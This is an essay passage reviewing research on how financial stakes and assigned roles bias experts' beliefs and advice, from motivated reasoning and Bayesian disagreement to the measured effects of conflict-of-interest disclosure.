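These people had a great deal to lose, but they were not reliable sources of warning. Employees saving for retirement bought the most company stock at firms whose shares had already risen, mortgage managers bought houses near the peak, and chief executives held on to shares that then collapsed. A large holding is not proof that a company is sound, even when the holder has information that outsiders lack.

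One reason may be that bad news is of little use to people who can't act on it. A trader who can sell tomorrow profits from learning it today, but an employee whose shares are locked up and whose skills are useful mainly in one industry can do little except worry. In theoretical work by the economist Roland Bénabou, which Cheng and colleagues cite, this kind of wishful thinking can spread between colleagues until a whole organisation shares it. That is a plausible account of a bank in 2006, but the house purchases are also consistent with an honest shared mistake.

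Selection is an equally plausible explanation. In a VoxEU column on the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong suggest that firms may prefer to employ people prone to over-optimism because they are cheaper to motivate. Bergman and Jenter make a similar argument about options.

The column also mentions a field experiment by Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper as evidence that pay can change beliefs. They found that badly designed pay distorted bank loan officers' judgment of loans. Because the experimenters chose how each officer was paid, selection can't explain the result. But the officers earned bonuses for their decisions on individual loans and did not own shares in the bank.

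The Google data could come closer to an answer than any of the studies of bankers if somebody combined them with records of each employee's shareholdings. Two engineers who joined in the same role a few months apart in 2005 could have very different gains on their share grants, only because the price rose between their start dates. Neither chose the size of the gain, so a difference in how optimistically they later bet would be hard to attribute to selection. The comparison would need to allow for the earlier engineer's slightly greater experience, which was associated with less optimism at Google.

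## Sincere belief and deliberate misstatement

The mortgage managers who bought second homes in 2005 and the Canadian advisers who put their own savings into expensive funds seem to have believed in what they sold. Other experts knowingly mislead people because it pays. Listeners get the same overconfident advice from both kinds of expert, but the two respond to different remedies.

### Would the expert bet on it?

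Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that leads an expert to sincerely believe what they want to be true. Strategic misrepresentation is when an expert says something they don't believe because it benefits them. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the expert would bet their own money on what they say.

Suppose an expert who owns shares in a drug company says its new drug is 95% likely to be safe. Someone privately offers a bet in which the expert wins $100 if the drug proves safe and loses $900 if it doesn't. An expert who believes the 95% figure expects to gain $50 on average (0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $900) and should accept. One who privately puts the chance at 80% expects to lose $100 on average and should refuse.

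Many experts probably do some of both. If a disinterested expert with the same evidence would say 60%, an expert who believes 80% and says 95% is 35 points too high. Of those points, 20 come from distorted belief and 15 from misrepresentation.

The test can give the wrong result for a cautious shareholder, who already has a large bet on the drug and might refuse to add to it despite believing their own claims. The test also can't show whether the stake caused the expert's belief.

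### How a stake can change a belief

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed that motives affect beliefs by changing how people recall, form and evaluate them. People who want to be accurate tend to use the methods of reasoning they think most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion tend to use the methods most likely to produce it.

Bias can begin with the search for evidence. An expert who hopes a drug is safe may look for studies that found no harm and stop after finding a few.

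Experts must also decide how hard to check each study, and people tend to hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard than welcome evidence. Suppose ten studies find a drug safe and ten find it harmful, and four in each group have a serious flaw that takes an hour to spot. An expert who checks all 20 is left with six on each side. An expert who wants the drug to be safe, and checks only the studies that found harm, is left with ten studies for the drug and six against. Every study this expert rejected was seriously flawed, so they can defend each decision with a clear conscience. Checking a surprising result harder than an expected one can be reasonable, so extra scrutiny is a sign of motivated reasoning only when it depends on what the expert wants.

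Finally, the expert chooses among defensible methods. If five reasonable analyses put the extra risk of a side effect at 0%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 6%, the expert can usually find a respectable argument for the one that gives 0%.

Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. A financial stake should therefore matter most where the evidence is ambiguous, as the findings on payments to oncologists also suggested.

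### The motorcycle case

The best-known experiments on how a stake affects belief use a real lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of material from the case. One student played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. The pair had half an hour to agree on a settlement. If they failed, the plaintiff received what a judge had awarded after reading the same material, and both sides paid legal costs. The students did not know the judge's award, which was $30,560.

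Before bargaining, each student wrote down what they thought the judge had awarded and what settlement would be fair. They knew their opponent would not see these answers, so exaggerating could not help them bargain. McAdams (1998), a review of legal experiments, reports that in the first version plaintiffs' predictions of the award were on average $14,527 higher than defendants', and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. Little real money was at stake. The defendant began with $10 and lost $1 for every $10,000 the plaintiff won, so the gap in predictions was worth about $1.45.

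Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, then varied when the students learned which side they were on. According to McAdams, 94% of pairs settled when they learned their side after reading the file, compared with 72% when they learned it before. The two sides' predictions differed only among students who knew their side while reading.

That result is hard to explain as lying. All the students had the same reason to exaggerate when they made their predictions, but only some had read the evidence already knowing whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. They also report signs of it in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

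Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers in a laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their sides first, but the difference was substantially smaller, and a Bayesian comparison of the old and new results favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, which seems generous given that comparison. They found that the students' self-serving weighting of the legal arguments accounted for the entire drop in settlements. The original gap of 22 percentage points is probably an overestimate.

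### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case with 98 business students. The students earned money or points towards their grade for predicting the judge's award accurately, so they had a stake in their predictions, as in the betting test. After reading the file, the members of 23 pairs also read a short paragraph that warned them that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list theirs.

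| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Plaintiffs and defendants disagreed by more than $20,000 without the list, even though they were paid for accuracy. With the list, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

In earlier work by the same team, telling students about the bias had no effect on their predictions or on settlements. Students who heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. The list, rather than the warning, therefore probably made the difference here. Babcock and colleagues also raise the possibility that the students guessed what the experimenters hoped to see.

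### Taking a side without being paid

Besides having a stake, these students had taken a side, which may bias people even when no money is involved. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, analysed a classroom exercise at two leading American law schools. Over six semesters, 391 students were randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or play the judge in mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case. Straight afterwards, they were asked in an anonymous survey who would win.

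Just over half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with just under a fifth of those who had argued against it. The gap was 30 percentage points, with an interval of 19 to 41. The judges' predictions fell in between. Most students had known their side for less than an hour, and those who had known it for five days showed about the same gap.

In two of the semesters, half of the students first read a reminder that they were now giving their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without. The 26-point estimate has a wide interval, from 0 to 52, so the reminder might help somewhat, but there is no good evidence that it does.

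Spamann thinks motivated reasoning is the wrong name for this, because the students made their predictions after the argument was over and had nothing to gain from either answer. Once people have built a case for one side, the evidence may seem to fit it better. If that is right, some of the bias in the motorcycle experiments came from playing a plaintiff or a defendant, not from the few dollars involved. It would also mean that an employee who defends the company's products every day could become biased without owning any shares, and that one who does own shares might remain biased after selling them.

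### Auditors and agents

An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays the bill. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman asked 139 auditors at one of America's four largest accounting firms to judge five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in question had hired them as its auditor. The other half read that they were working for an investor considering buying into it.

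The auditors approved the company's accounting 29% of the time when they imagined working for the company and 21% when they imagined working for the investor, a statistically significant difference. Their own valuations also favoured the company more when it was the client, but that difference could have been due to chance. The effect appeared even though the consent form mentioned "auditor independence and bias" and the auditors had recently left Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. Both should have made them careful. But nobody paid them for accuracy, so the experiment can't show what they would have bet on.

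Two laboratory experiments in the same paper come closer. The participants were 224 people, mostly in their twenties, who answered newspaper advertisements and campus flyers, rather than auditors. In groups of four, they played the buyer and seller of a small company and an agent for each. All four read the same information. The agents first advised their clients on the price, then gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. Agents earned an extra $3 if the private valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the value that eight professors of accounting and finance had given the company.

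In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, while buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. The agents seem to have believed these figures, since they were paid only for accuracy at that point.

Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat $9, some received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million the price moved in their client's favour, and some received $3 plus whatever the client chose to give them afterwards, up to $10. The form of payment made no significant difference to private valuations, and agents on the flat fee were biased too. This is weak evidence that money doesn't matter, because there were only about nine agents for each combination of side and payment, and the sums were a few dollars.

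Moore and colleagues offer a reason why money might change beliefs less than a relationship does. People who take a client's side for an obvious reward can tell themselves they did it for the money, and needn't change their minds. If there is no obvious reward, they may resolve the discomfort by coming to agree with the client. On this account, a fee for a particular answer would tend to produce misrepresentation. Shares might be more likely to change beliefs, because their owner isn't paid for any one statement and so can't as easily tell themselves they said it for the money.

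The agents may instead have given biased private valuations only to stay consistent with what they had told their clients. An extra $3 might be too little to make them contradict themselves, even in private. But they could also choose to double the bonus to $6 by accepting a stricter target, an error of no more than $1.5 million. In the second laboratory experiment, 57% of them took this bet, and only 25% had valuations close enough to win it.

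### Learning about the commission first or last

In *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020), participants recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission that depended on their choice. Some learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others only after they had evaluated them privately. Institutional Investor's *Advisor Ethics Can Resemble a House of Mirrors* reports that the experiments involved more than 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

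A hypothetical example shows how the design separates lying from self-deception. Suppose that 30 of 100 advisers would recommend an investment if it carried no commission. When advisers hear of a commission only after making up their minds, 40 recommend it. The ten extra advisers have changed their advice without new evidence about the investment, so they are probably knowingly putting their pay first. When advisers hear of the commission at the start, 60 recommend it. Lying can't easily explain the further 20, because a liar would recommend the investment no matter when they heard of the commission. The commission seems to have changed the advice of those 20 only because they knew about it while they were still forming a view.

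The real advisers were more likely to give biased advice when they learned about the commission first. According to Gneezy and colleagues, learning about it first also changed what the advisers believed about the investments and which one they preferred. Advice remained biased when advisers had only minimal justifications for it, but the bias disappeared when the experimenters removed every justification, which is the limit Kunda proposed.

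Some people seem to know that they are prone to distorting their own beliefs. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) let more than 9,000 participants choose between conditions that made such distortion easier or harder. Of these, 30% preferred the conditions that made it harder, while over 40% preferred those that made it easier, even when this cost them something. An earlier version, *Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment* (2020), reports that the participants included financial and legal professionals.

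The experiment then randomly determined whether people got the conditions they had asked for. Wanting to avoid self-serving behaviour was not enough without the conditions that limited it. The finding also blurs the line between sincere and deliberate error. Someone who chooses to see their reward first, and then sincerely comes to believe the profitable answer, would pass the betting test but is still partly responsible for the error.

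Not every experiment on convenient beliefs has replicated. Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated a 2015 study in which people seemed to excuse their own selfishness by thinking badly of others. With a larger sample, the effect did not appear, and beliefs leaned slightly the other way if anything. Both studies concerned beliefs about other people's behaviour, not expert advice, so the failed replication doesn't directly contradict the findings on commissions. Lai, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility*, have registered a laboratory replication of Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's commission experiment. It is under way and due to finish in February 2027.

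### When self-deception costs little

A false belief can be expensive, because people act on it and the action goes wrong. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole treat beliefs as partly a matter of what people would like to think, so that someone gains comfort or confidence from a pleasant belief and pays for it in worse decisions. How much they pay depends on whether their own view affects what happens to them:

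expected cost of a pleasant belief = chance that it is wrong × chance that the person's own view decides the outcome × what that person then loses

Suppose an employee has $1 million of shares in a company and would like to believe that its new product has no serious flaw. There is a 20% chance that it has one, in which case the shares will become worthless unless somebody stops the launch. In a large company, there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that this employee's doubts would change the decision. Believing that the product is sound therefore costs the employee, on average, 0.2 × 0.001 × $1 million, or $200. Believing that it is flawed might mean arguing with colleagues and wondering whether years of work were wasted, and plenty of people would pay more than $200 to avoid that.

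If the employee could sell the shares tomorrow, the same pleasant belief could lead them to keep the shares and lose up to $200,000. So a large holding should make its owner careful only if the owner can act on an accurate belief.

The formula also includes only the believer's own losses. A surgeon who wrongly believes that an implant is safe may decide alone whether to use it, but the patient suffers most of the harm.

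The theory implies that wishful thinking should shrink when people would lose their own money by being wrong. The bankers' houses and the advisers' personal portfolios count against this simple version, because those mistakes cost them a lot. Perhaps the beliefs formed at work, where they were convenient and being wrong cost little, and people did not reconsider them at home. Or perhaps these people made an ordinary mistake unrelated to their pay. The laboratory experiments can't settle this, because the most an agent could miss out on by misjudging E-Settle was $6.

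### Remedies for liars and for believers

Penalties for lying deter people who know they are lying. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 raised the criminal penalties for accounting fraud in the United States, and Moore and colleagues argue that such laws are based on the assumption that auditors can simply choose to be objective. An auditor who sincerely thinks the accounts are sound sees no fraud to avoid. The auditor also knows the client personally, while punishment is remote and unlikely.

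Moore and colleagues concede that nobody in their experiments faced punishment, and that other researchers expect the threat of lawsuits to keep professionals honest. A penalty for being wrong, rather than for lying, could in principle influence even a sincere believer, because it would give them a reason to avoid mistaken beliefs. But it would also punish auditors who judged well and were unlucky.

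Asking experts whether they believe what they say does not detect motivated reasoning, because a sincere but biased expert will truthfully say yes. That expert's private emails will also agree with their public statements. Finding no private doubts is therefore good evidence against misrepresentation but hardly any evidence against motivated reasoning. Asking people directly about their bias is more useful, but their answers are still inaccurate. In the second laboratory experiment, sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuations by $1.1 million, but their valuations were about $2.4 million above the experts'. Buyers' agents thought their valuations were $0.6 million too low, but they were about $2.6 million below the experts'. Correcting for the bias that either group reported would have removed less than half of it.

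Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* for the process by which professionals become compromised without noticing. If it works as the experiments suggest, intervening while experts are still forming a view should do more good than questioning them afterwards. Saccardo, quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, suggests telling financial advisers about their commission later and leaving less room for ambiguity in their judgments. Delaying the information is feasible when the payment is new, but an expert who has held shares for five years already knows which answer would benefit them financially. They could still assess a product without knowing which company made it.

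## Bias and reasonable disagreement

The experiments on lawsuits and commissions assigned financial stakes at random, so differences in earlier opinions couldn't explain the gap between the groups. Outside the laboratory, people often infer bias from disagreement alone, even though two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree. For example, if a shareholder stays confident and an outsider stays worried after reading the same safety report, the outsider might attribute the shareholder's confidence to the shares.

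### How unbiased people come to disagree

The argument that such a disagreement may be innocent has four premises:

1. A person who reasons well starts with a prior, the probability they gave the claim before seeing the new evidence, and revises it by Bayes' rule.
2. Two people can have different priors without either having made a mistake, because they know different things.
3. People with different priors who see the same evidence and revise correctly usually still disagree afterwards.
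4. How far a person should trust a source depends partly on their prior, so two people may also reasonably disagree about how strong the evidence is.

If all four are true, nobody can infer bias just from a shareholder being more confident than an outsider.

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

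The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose an optimist thinks a product is 80% likely to be safe and a sceptic thinks it is 20% likely. The product then passes a test that safe products are twice as likely to pass as unsafe ones. The optimist's odds go from 4 (80/20) to 8, a probability of 89%. The sceptic's odds go from 0.25 to 0.5, a probability of 33%. Both have revised correctly, but the gap between them has shrunk only from 60 points to 56.

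More passes would slowly bring their estimates together. The sceptic needs four such passes, all independent, to reach the 80% at which the optimist began. After ten, both would be above 99%. A disagreement that persists despite a lot of clear evidence is therefore more suspicious than one about a new product that has had only a few tests.

The premise about priors is the easiest to dispute. An optimist's 80% may reflect earlier evidence, as when a company pays for a large trial because its small trials went well, but it may also reflect years of wanting the product to be safe. Bayes' rule is a method for revising a prior and can't show whether the person had good reasons for it.

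### Distrusting unwelcome evidence

The optimist and the sceptic can also reasonably disagree about whether to believe a report. Suppose half of all testing laboratories always get the right answer, while the other half do no better than a coin toss. A laboratory that neither person knows reports that the product is unsafe.

| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the product is safe, before the report | 80% | 20% |
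| Chance the product is safe, after the report | 57% | 8% |
| Chance the laboratory is competent, before the report | 50% | 50% |
| Chance the laboratory is competent, after the report | 29% | 62% |

The optimist thought a competent laboratory had only a 20% chance of reporting that the product was unsafe and a careless one had a 50% chance, so a careless laboratory was 2.5 times as likely to produce this report. The optimist now trusts the laboratory less, but has also cut their estimate of the product's safety by 23 points, which an observer who heard them call the laboratory careless might miss and think they were making an excuse. The sceptic expected a competent laboratory to find a problem, so the same report makes the sceptic trust the laboratory more.

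Checking the report carefully is also more worthwhile for the optimist, who has a 71% chance of finding that the laboratory is careless, compared with 38% for the sceptic. *Reasoning about climate change* similarly argues that, in public disputes, it can be rational to conclude that a source is unreliable when its evidence contradicts much of what a person knows about the topic.

This defence has limits. A bad report from the laboratory should never make the optimist more confident that the product is safe, however little they trust the laboratory. Someone who checks only unwelcome evidence should also allow for flaws in the evidence they did not check. The expert in the earlier example who examined ten studies that found harm, and rejected four, should have guessed that about four of the ten unexamined favourable studies were flawed too. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or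 Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, cite substantial evidence that people don't make this kind of correction.

### Why many findings of motivated reasoning are ambiguous

Much of the research on motivated reasoning concerns politics. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that two standard designs in this research often can't isolate the effect of motives. In one, experimenters describe the same research methods to everyone, but tell some people that the study reached a conclusion their party likes and others that it reached the opposite. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly source for some people and an unfriendly source for others.

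People who rate a study more highly when its conclusion suits them may not be biased. Changing the conclusion also changes how well the study fits what they already believed, and a surprising conclusion gives them reason to suspect a hidden flaw. Changing the source has a similar problem, because people who think their own party usually supports good policies will treat its endorsement as evidence that a policy is good.

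The difficulty goes beyond these two designs. Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, models motivated reasoners as people who act as if they had received an extra piece of evidence for the answer they like. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, this adds one more factor:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio × motive factor

An unbiased person has a motive factor of 1. Suppose an expert starts at 20%, like the sceptic, but owns shares that give them a motive factor of 16. When the product passes its test, their odds become 0.25 × 2 × 16 = 8, which is a probability of 89%, the same as the honest optimist's. If the motive factor applies only once, another pass will raise both to 94%.

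Andrew Little, a political scientist who has analysed the problem formally, treats this as a central obstacle, as does Salvatore Nunnari. If people believe something because they want to, they respond to new information much like people who believe it because of earlier evidence. A researcher who knows someone's prior and final beliefs still can't tell whether the change was correct without knowing the right likelihood ratio, which nobody knows for most evidence outside the laboratory.

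People can also make mistakes that have nothing to do with money or anything else they want, such as reading every new finding as support for what they already believe. *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm (PMRP)* suggests that new issues help separate this habit from motivated reasoning, because people with no existing belief about an issue have nothing to confirm but may still prefer one answer.

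This means that many well-known results are weak evidence about whether people reason well. *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (2025) argues that earlier research as a whole does not justify claims that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable.

### Changing the motive, or the order of the evidence

Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that a test for bias can succeed only if the experimenter changes the motive. If the motive is assigned at random, as in the experiments on commissions, prior beliefs can't explain the result. Merola argues that nobody had yet done this cleanly for party loyalty.

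Little and Nunnari added a second safeguard based on Bayes' rule. Under that rule, the order in which people receive information shouldn't affect their final beliefs, just as 4 × 2 × 3 equals 4 × 3 × 2. But if a motive distorts how people read evidence, it should matter more when they have it before they start reading.

In Little and Nunnari's first experiment, Americans read about real ballot proposals and learned which party's politicians supported a proposal either before or after reading arguments about it. An endorsement from their own side moved their voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable argument did, but it had no more effect when people learned of it before the arguments than after. Little and Nunnari conclude that people were probably treating the endorsement as information, though earlier researchers might have taken its large effect for bias.

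In the second experiment, people were randomly assigned to write an argument for or against a proposal, with a bonus for being persuasive. Among those who learned their side only after reading the evidence, people assigned to argue in favour were 7.1 percentage points more likely to support the proposal than people assigned to argue against. The gap was 4.7 points larger among those who learned their side beforehand. About half of that extra gap arose while people were reading, which suggests that they gave more weight to evidence that helped their side. This fits the earlier finding that litigants' predictions diverged only when they knew their side before reading the file.

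### Messages that should change nobody's mind

An experimenter can also avoid the problem by setting how reliable the evidence is, because they then know how far people should change their minds. Thaler used messages from which an unbiased person should learn nothing about the source.

About 1,000 Americans answered questions on nine political topics, such as crime and racial discrimination, and one about their own performance. For each, they gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was above their number, or that it was below. The message came at random from one of two sources, one always right and the other always wrong, and they had to judge which had sent it.

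Suppose somebody says the answer is equally likely to be above or below 60, then receives a message that it is above 60. The message is true if it came from the accurate source and false if it came from the inaccurate one. Since the person considers the two possible answers equally likely, the message is no evidence about which source sent it. That holds whatever number they started with, so different priors can't explain a difference in trust.

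People nevertheless thought messages favouring their own party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the accurate source than messages against it (standard error 0.6 points). The effect was statistically significant for eight of the nine political topics, and Thaler found it again a year later in a preregistered replication with new participants. Participants also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true ones that corrected them.

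Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, used the same design to test whether people simply believe what makes them happy. More than 1,500 people judged messages on topics such as infant mortality and children's survival from leukaemia. They rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, a difference not distinguishable from zero given a standard error of 0.7. In the same experiments, people rated messages that suited their party 5.3 points more likely to be true, and messages that praised their own performance 8.5 points more likely.

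In these experiments, wanting something to be true did not bias people when it had no bearing on their identity or self-image. An employee who helped build a product has both self-image and shares at stake, and the experiments are much better evidence that self-image biases judgment than that money does.

Experts might be more biased than other people if they are better at finding reasons for what they want to believe. *Bayesian or biased?* tested a version of this idea by comparing people's political beliefs after they saw new evidence with those of an unbiased Bayesian. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the Bayesian's beliefs, and there was little sign that they were better at defending their party's view. But analytic thinking isn't expertise, and an expert can draw on many more arguments than a survey respondent can.

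### Good news and bad news about money

Other experiments compare how people respond to good and bad news of equal strength. Suppose someone thinks they are equally likely to be in the top or bottom half on a test, and then receives a signal that is right two-thirds of the time. Good news should take them from 50% to 67%, and bad news from 50% to 33%. Someone who goes up to 67% but down only to 45% has updated asymmetrically. After one good and one bad signal, that person would end up at about 62%, although the two signals cancel out and should leave them at 50%.

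Thaler lists three experiments in which people responded more to good news than to bad, and five in which they did not. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* found this asymmetry in beliefs about personal hazards, even after controlling for prior beliefs. Its results differ in part from those of an earlier team that had also simulated unbiased updating. In an experiment by Drobner, people updated optimistically when they did not expect to learn the truth immediately, and evenly when they did. Quick feedback may have had a similar effect in Google's prediction market, where optimism faded over time.

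Many of these experiments concern intelligence or other personal qualities, so they involve self-image as well as preference. Barron's *Belief updating* (2020) tested whether the asymmetry also appears when only money is at stake, and found no evidence that it does and no sizeable subgroup of people who favoured good news. Coutts's *Good News and Bad News Are Still News* compared news about oneself, news about money and neutral news, and its results also count against a general good-news effect.

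*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao 2026) cites work by Mayraz in which randomly assigned financial stakes shifted people's beliefs towards the outcome that paid them more, especially when they were more uncertain. Experiments by Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking when people faced possible losses but not when they faced possible gains. If that holds more widely, a shareholder who could lose wealth they already have may be more prone to wishful thinking than a job applicant who hopes to gain it.

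Qiao's own experiment suggests one reason for the disagreement. Participants saw a ball drawn from a hidden urn and estimated the chance that it was urn X. The ball could have come from either of two carts, and the same colour could be evidence for X if it came from one cart and against X if it came from the other. In one part of the experiment, participants received more money if the urn was X, whatever they reported, which is the same kind of stake a shareholder has.

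The extra payment raised the reported chance of urn X by 1.7 percentage points on average. More than 60% of participants weighed both carts, and the payment raised their estimates by only 0.5 points. About 17% seemed to settle on whichever cart best fitted the colour they saw and ignore the other, and the payment raised their estimates by 8.4 points.

Picking one explanation can magnify a small bias. Suppose complaints about a product have fallen, either because it has improved or because customers have stopped bothering to complain. The product is 90% likely to be safe on the first explanation and 30% likely on the second. Someone who gives the explanations weights of 48% and 52% thinks the product is 59% likely to be safe. If their financial stake shifts the weights to 52% and 48%, their estimate rises only to 61%. The same shift moves the estimate of someone who adopts the likelier explanation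 from 30% to 90%.

Qiao's theory implies that the payment should matter most when the two explanations fit about equally well. The estimates pointed that way, but not strongly enough to rule out chance. Engelmann and colleagues also found more wishful thinking when the evidence was more ambiguous, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict. But in another experiment Qiao cites, on people's beliefs about themselves, participants favoured good news most when they knew how accurate it was, and not at all when its accuracy was ambiguous.

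The laboratory evidence therefore supports a small average effect of modest payments on belief, perhaps with a larger one for a minority of people.

### A shareholder who thinks the product is safe

Suppose a shareholder thinks a company's product is 89% likely to be safe, while an outsider who has seen the same tests says 33%. The shareholder may have had good reasons to start at 80%, and bought the shares because of those reasons. Or they may have started at 20% and raised their estimate more than the tests justified because they owned the shares. Both explanations fit the two numbers exactly, and both are consistent with the shareholder finding fault with every unfavourable study.

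Only a change in belief after the stake changes would distinguish bias from a difference in priors. If a company unexpectedly gave some employees a large grant of shares, and those employees then became more confident than similar colleagues who saw the same tests but received no shares, their priors could not explain the difference.

A sale of shares would be a less revealing test, because a shareholder's confidence could outlast the shares that helped to create it.

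## Safeguards and their measured effects

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a confident shareholder is biased, so institutions adopt rules that apply to everyone with a stake. These rules require disclosure of the stake, or change who makes the judgment, how they make it, or who pays them. Disclosure is by far the most common. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it.

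### Telling the audience about the stake

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosing an adviser's stake helps people discount the advice. They recruited 147 students as advisers or estimators. Advisers closely examined six jars of coins, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value for each to an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned up to $5 for a close guess.

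Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more, up to $5.50, when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators paired with these conflicted advisers read a note in bold type about how the adviser was paid, and the rest received no warning. The figures below come from Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

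| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, no warning | Adviser paid for high guesses, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Conflicted advisers suggested $4 more when they knew that the estimator would read the warning. Estimators who read it moved about $2.50 further from the suggestion, but this was too little to cancel the extra exaggeration and could have been due to chance. They made larger errors and earned less than estimators who received no warning ($1.25 a round compared with $1.59), although the difference in earnings was only borderline significant.

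Cain gives two reasons why a warning might make advice worse. Advisers who expect the client to discount their advice may inflate it to compensate. Advisers who would normally feel guilty about misleading a client may also feel that it is acceptable once the client has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments.

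Clients also find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some were first warned that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

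In the coin experiment, most people underestimated the value of the jars, so an inflated suggestion was often closer to the truth than an honest one. The average guess after a warning, $18.14, was almost exactly right, and errors were larger because the guesses were more scattered. Cain therefore repeated the experiment with 261 people, who estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,000 without disclosure (24% too high) and $255,000 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand (34% too high). Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $204,000 whether or not they disclosed it.

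Disclosure has worked better in other experiments, and researchers disagree about which experiments are more realistic. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A sincerely biased expert would give the audience no such clue. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

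### Conflicts that advisers can refuse

In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested the effect of letting advisers turn down a conflict of interest, which the advisers in the coin experiment could not do. Their advisers knew how many dots were filled in on a grid of 900. Each client saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for a guess within ten of the right number.

In an initial experiment with 97 pairs, the advisers could not choose how they were paid. They earned $5 if the client guessed too high and $10 if the client was at least 100 too high. Disclosure made the advice more biased, as it had with the coins. Advisers overstated the number of dots by 92 on average when they had to disclose how they were paid, and by 29 when they did not.

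Sah and Loewenstein then let 101 new advisers choose between that kind of conflict and a payment of $5 if the client was accurate. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflict. When advisers knew that the client would learn of their choice, 33% did. With disclosure, average advice fell from 62 dots too high to 8, and the share of clients who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Of the advisers who refused the conflict and gave a reason, 74% gave a purely ethical one. Advisers who refused earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted.

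A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, gave similar results. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory. When disclosure was voluntary, 20 of 85 accepted it, and all 65 who refused told their clients so. Advisers who accepted the conflict under compulsory disclosure still overstated the number of dots by 146 on average. Disclosure reduced the number of conflicted advisers but did not make the remaining ones more honest.

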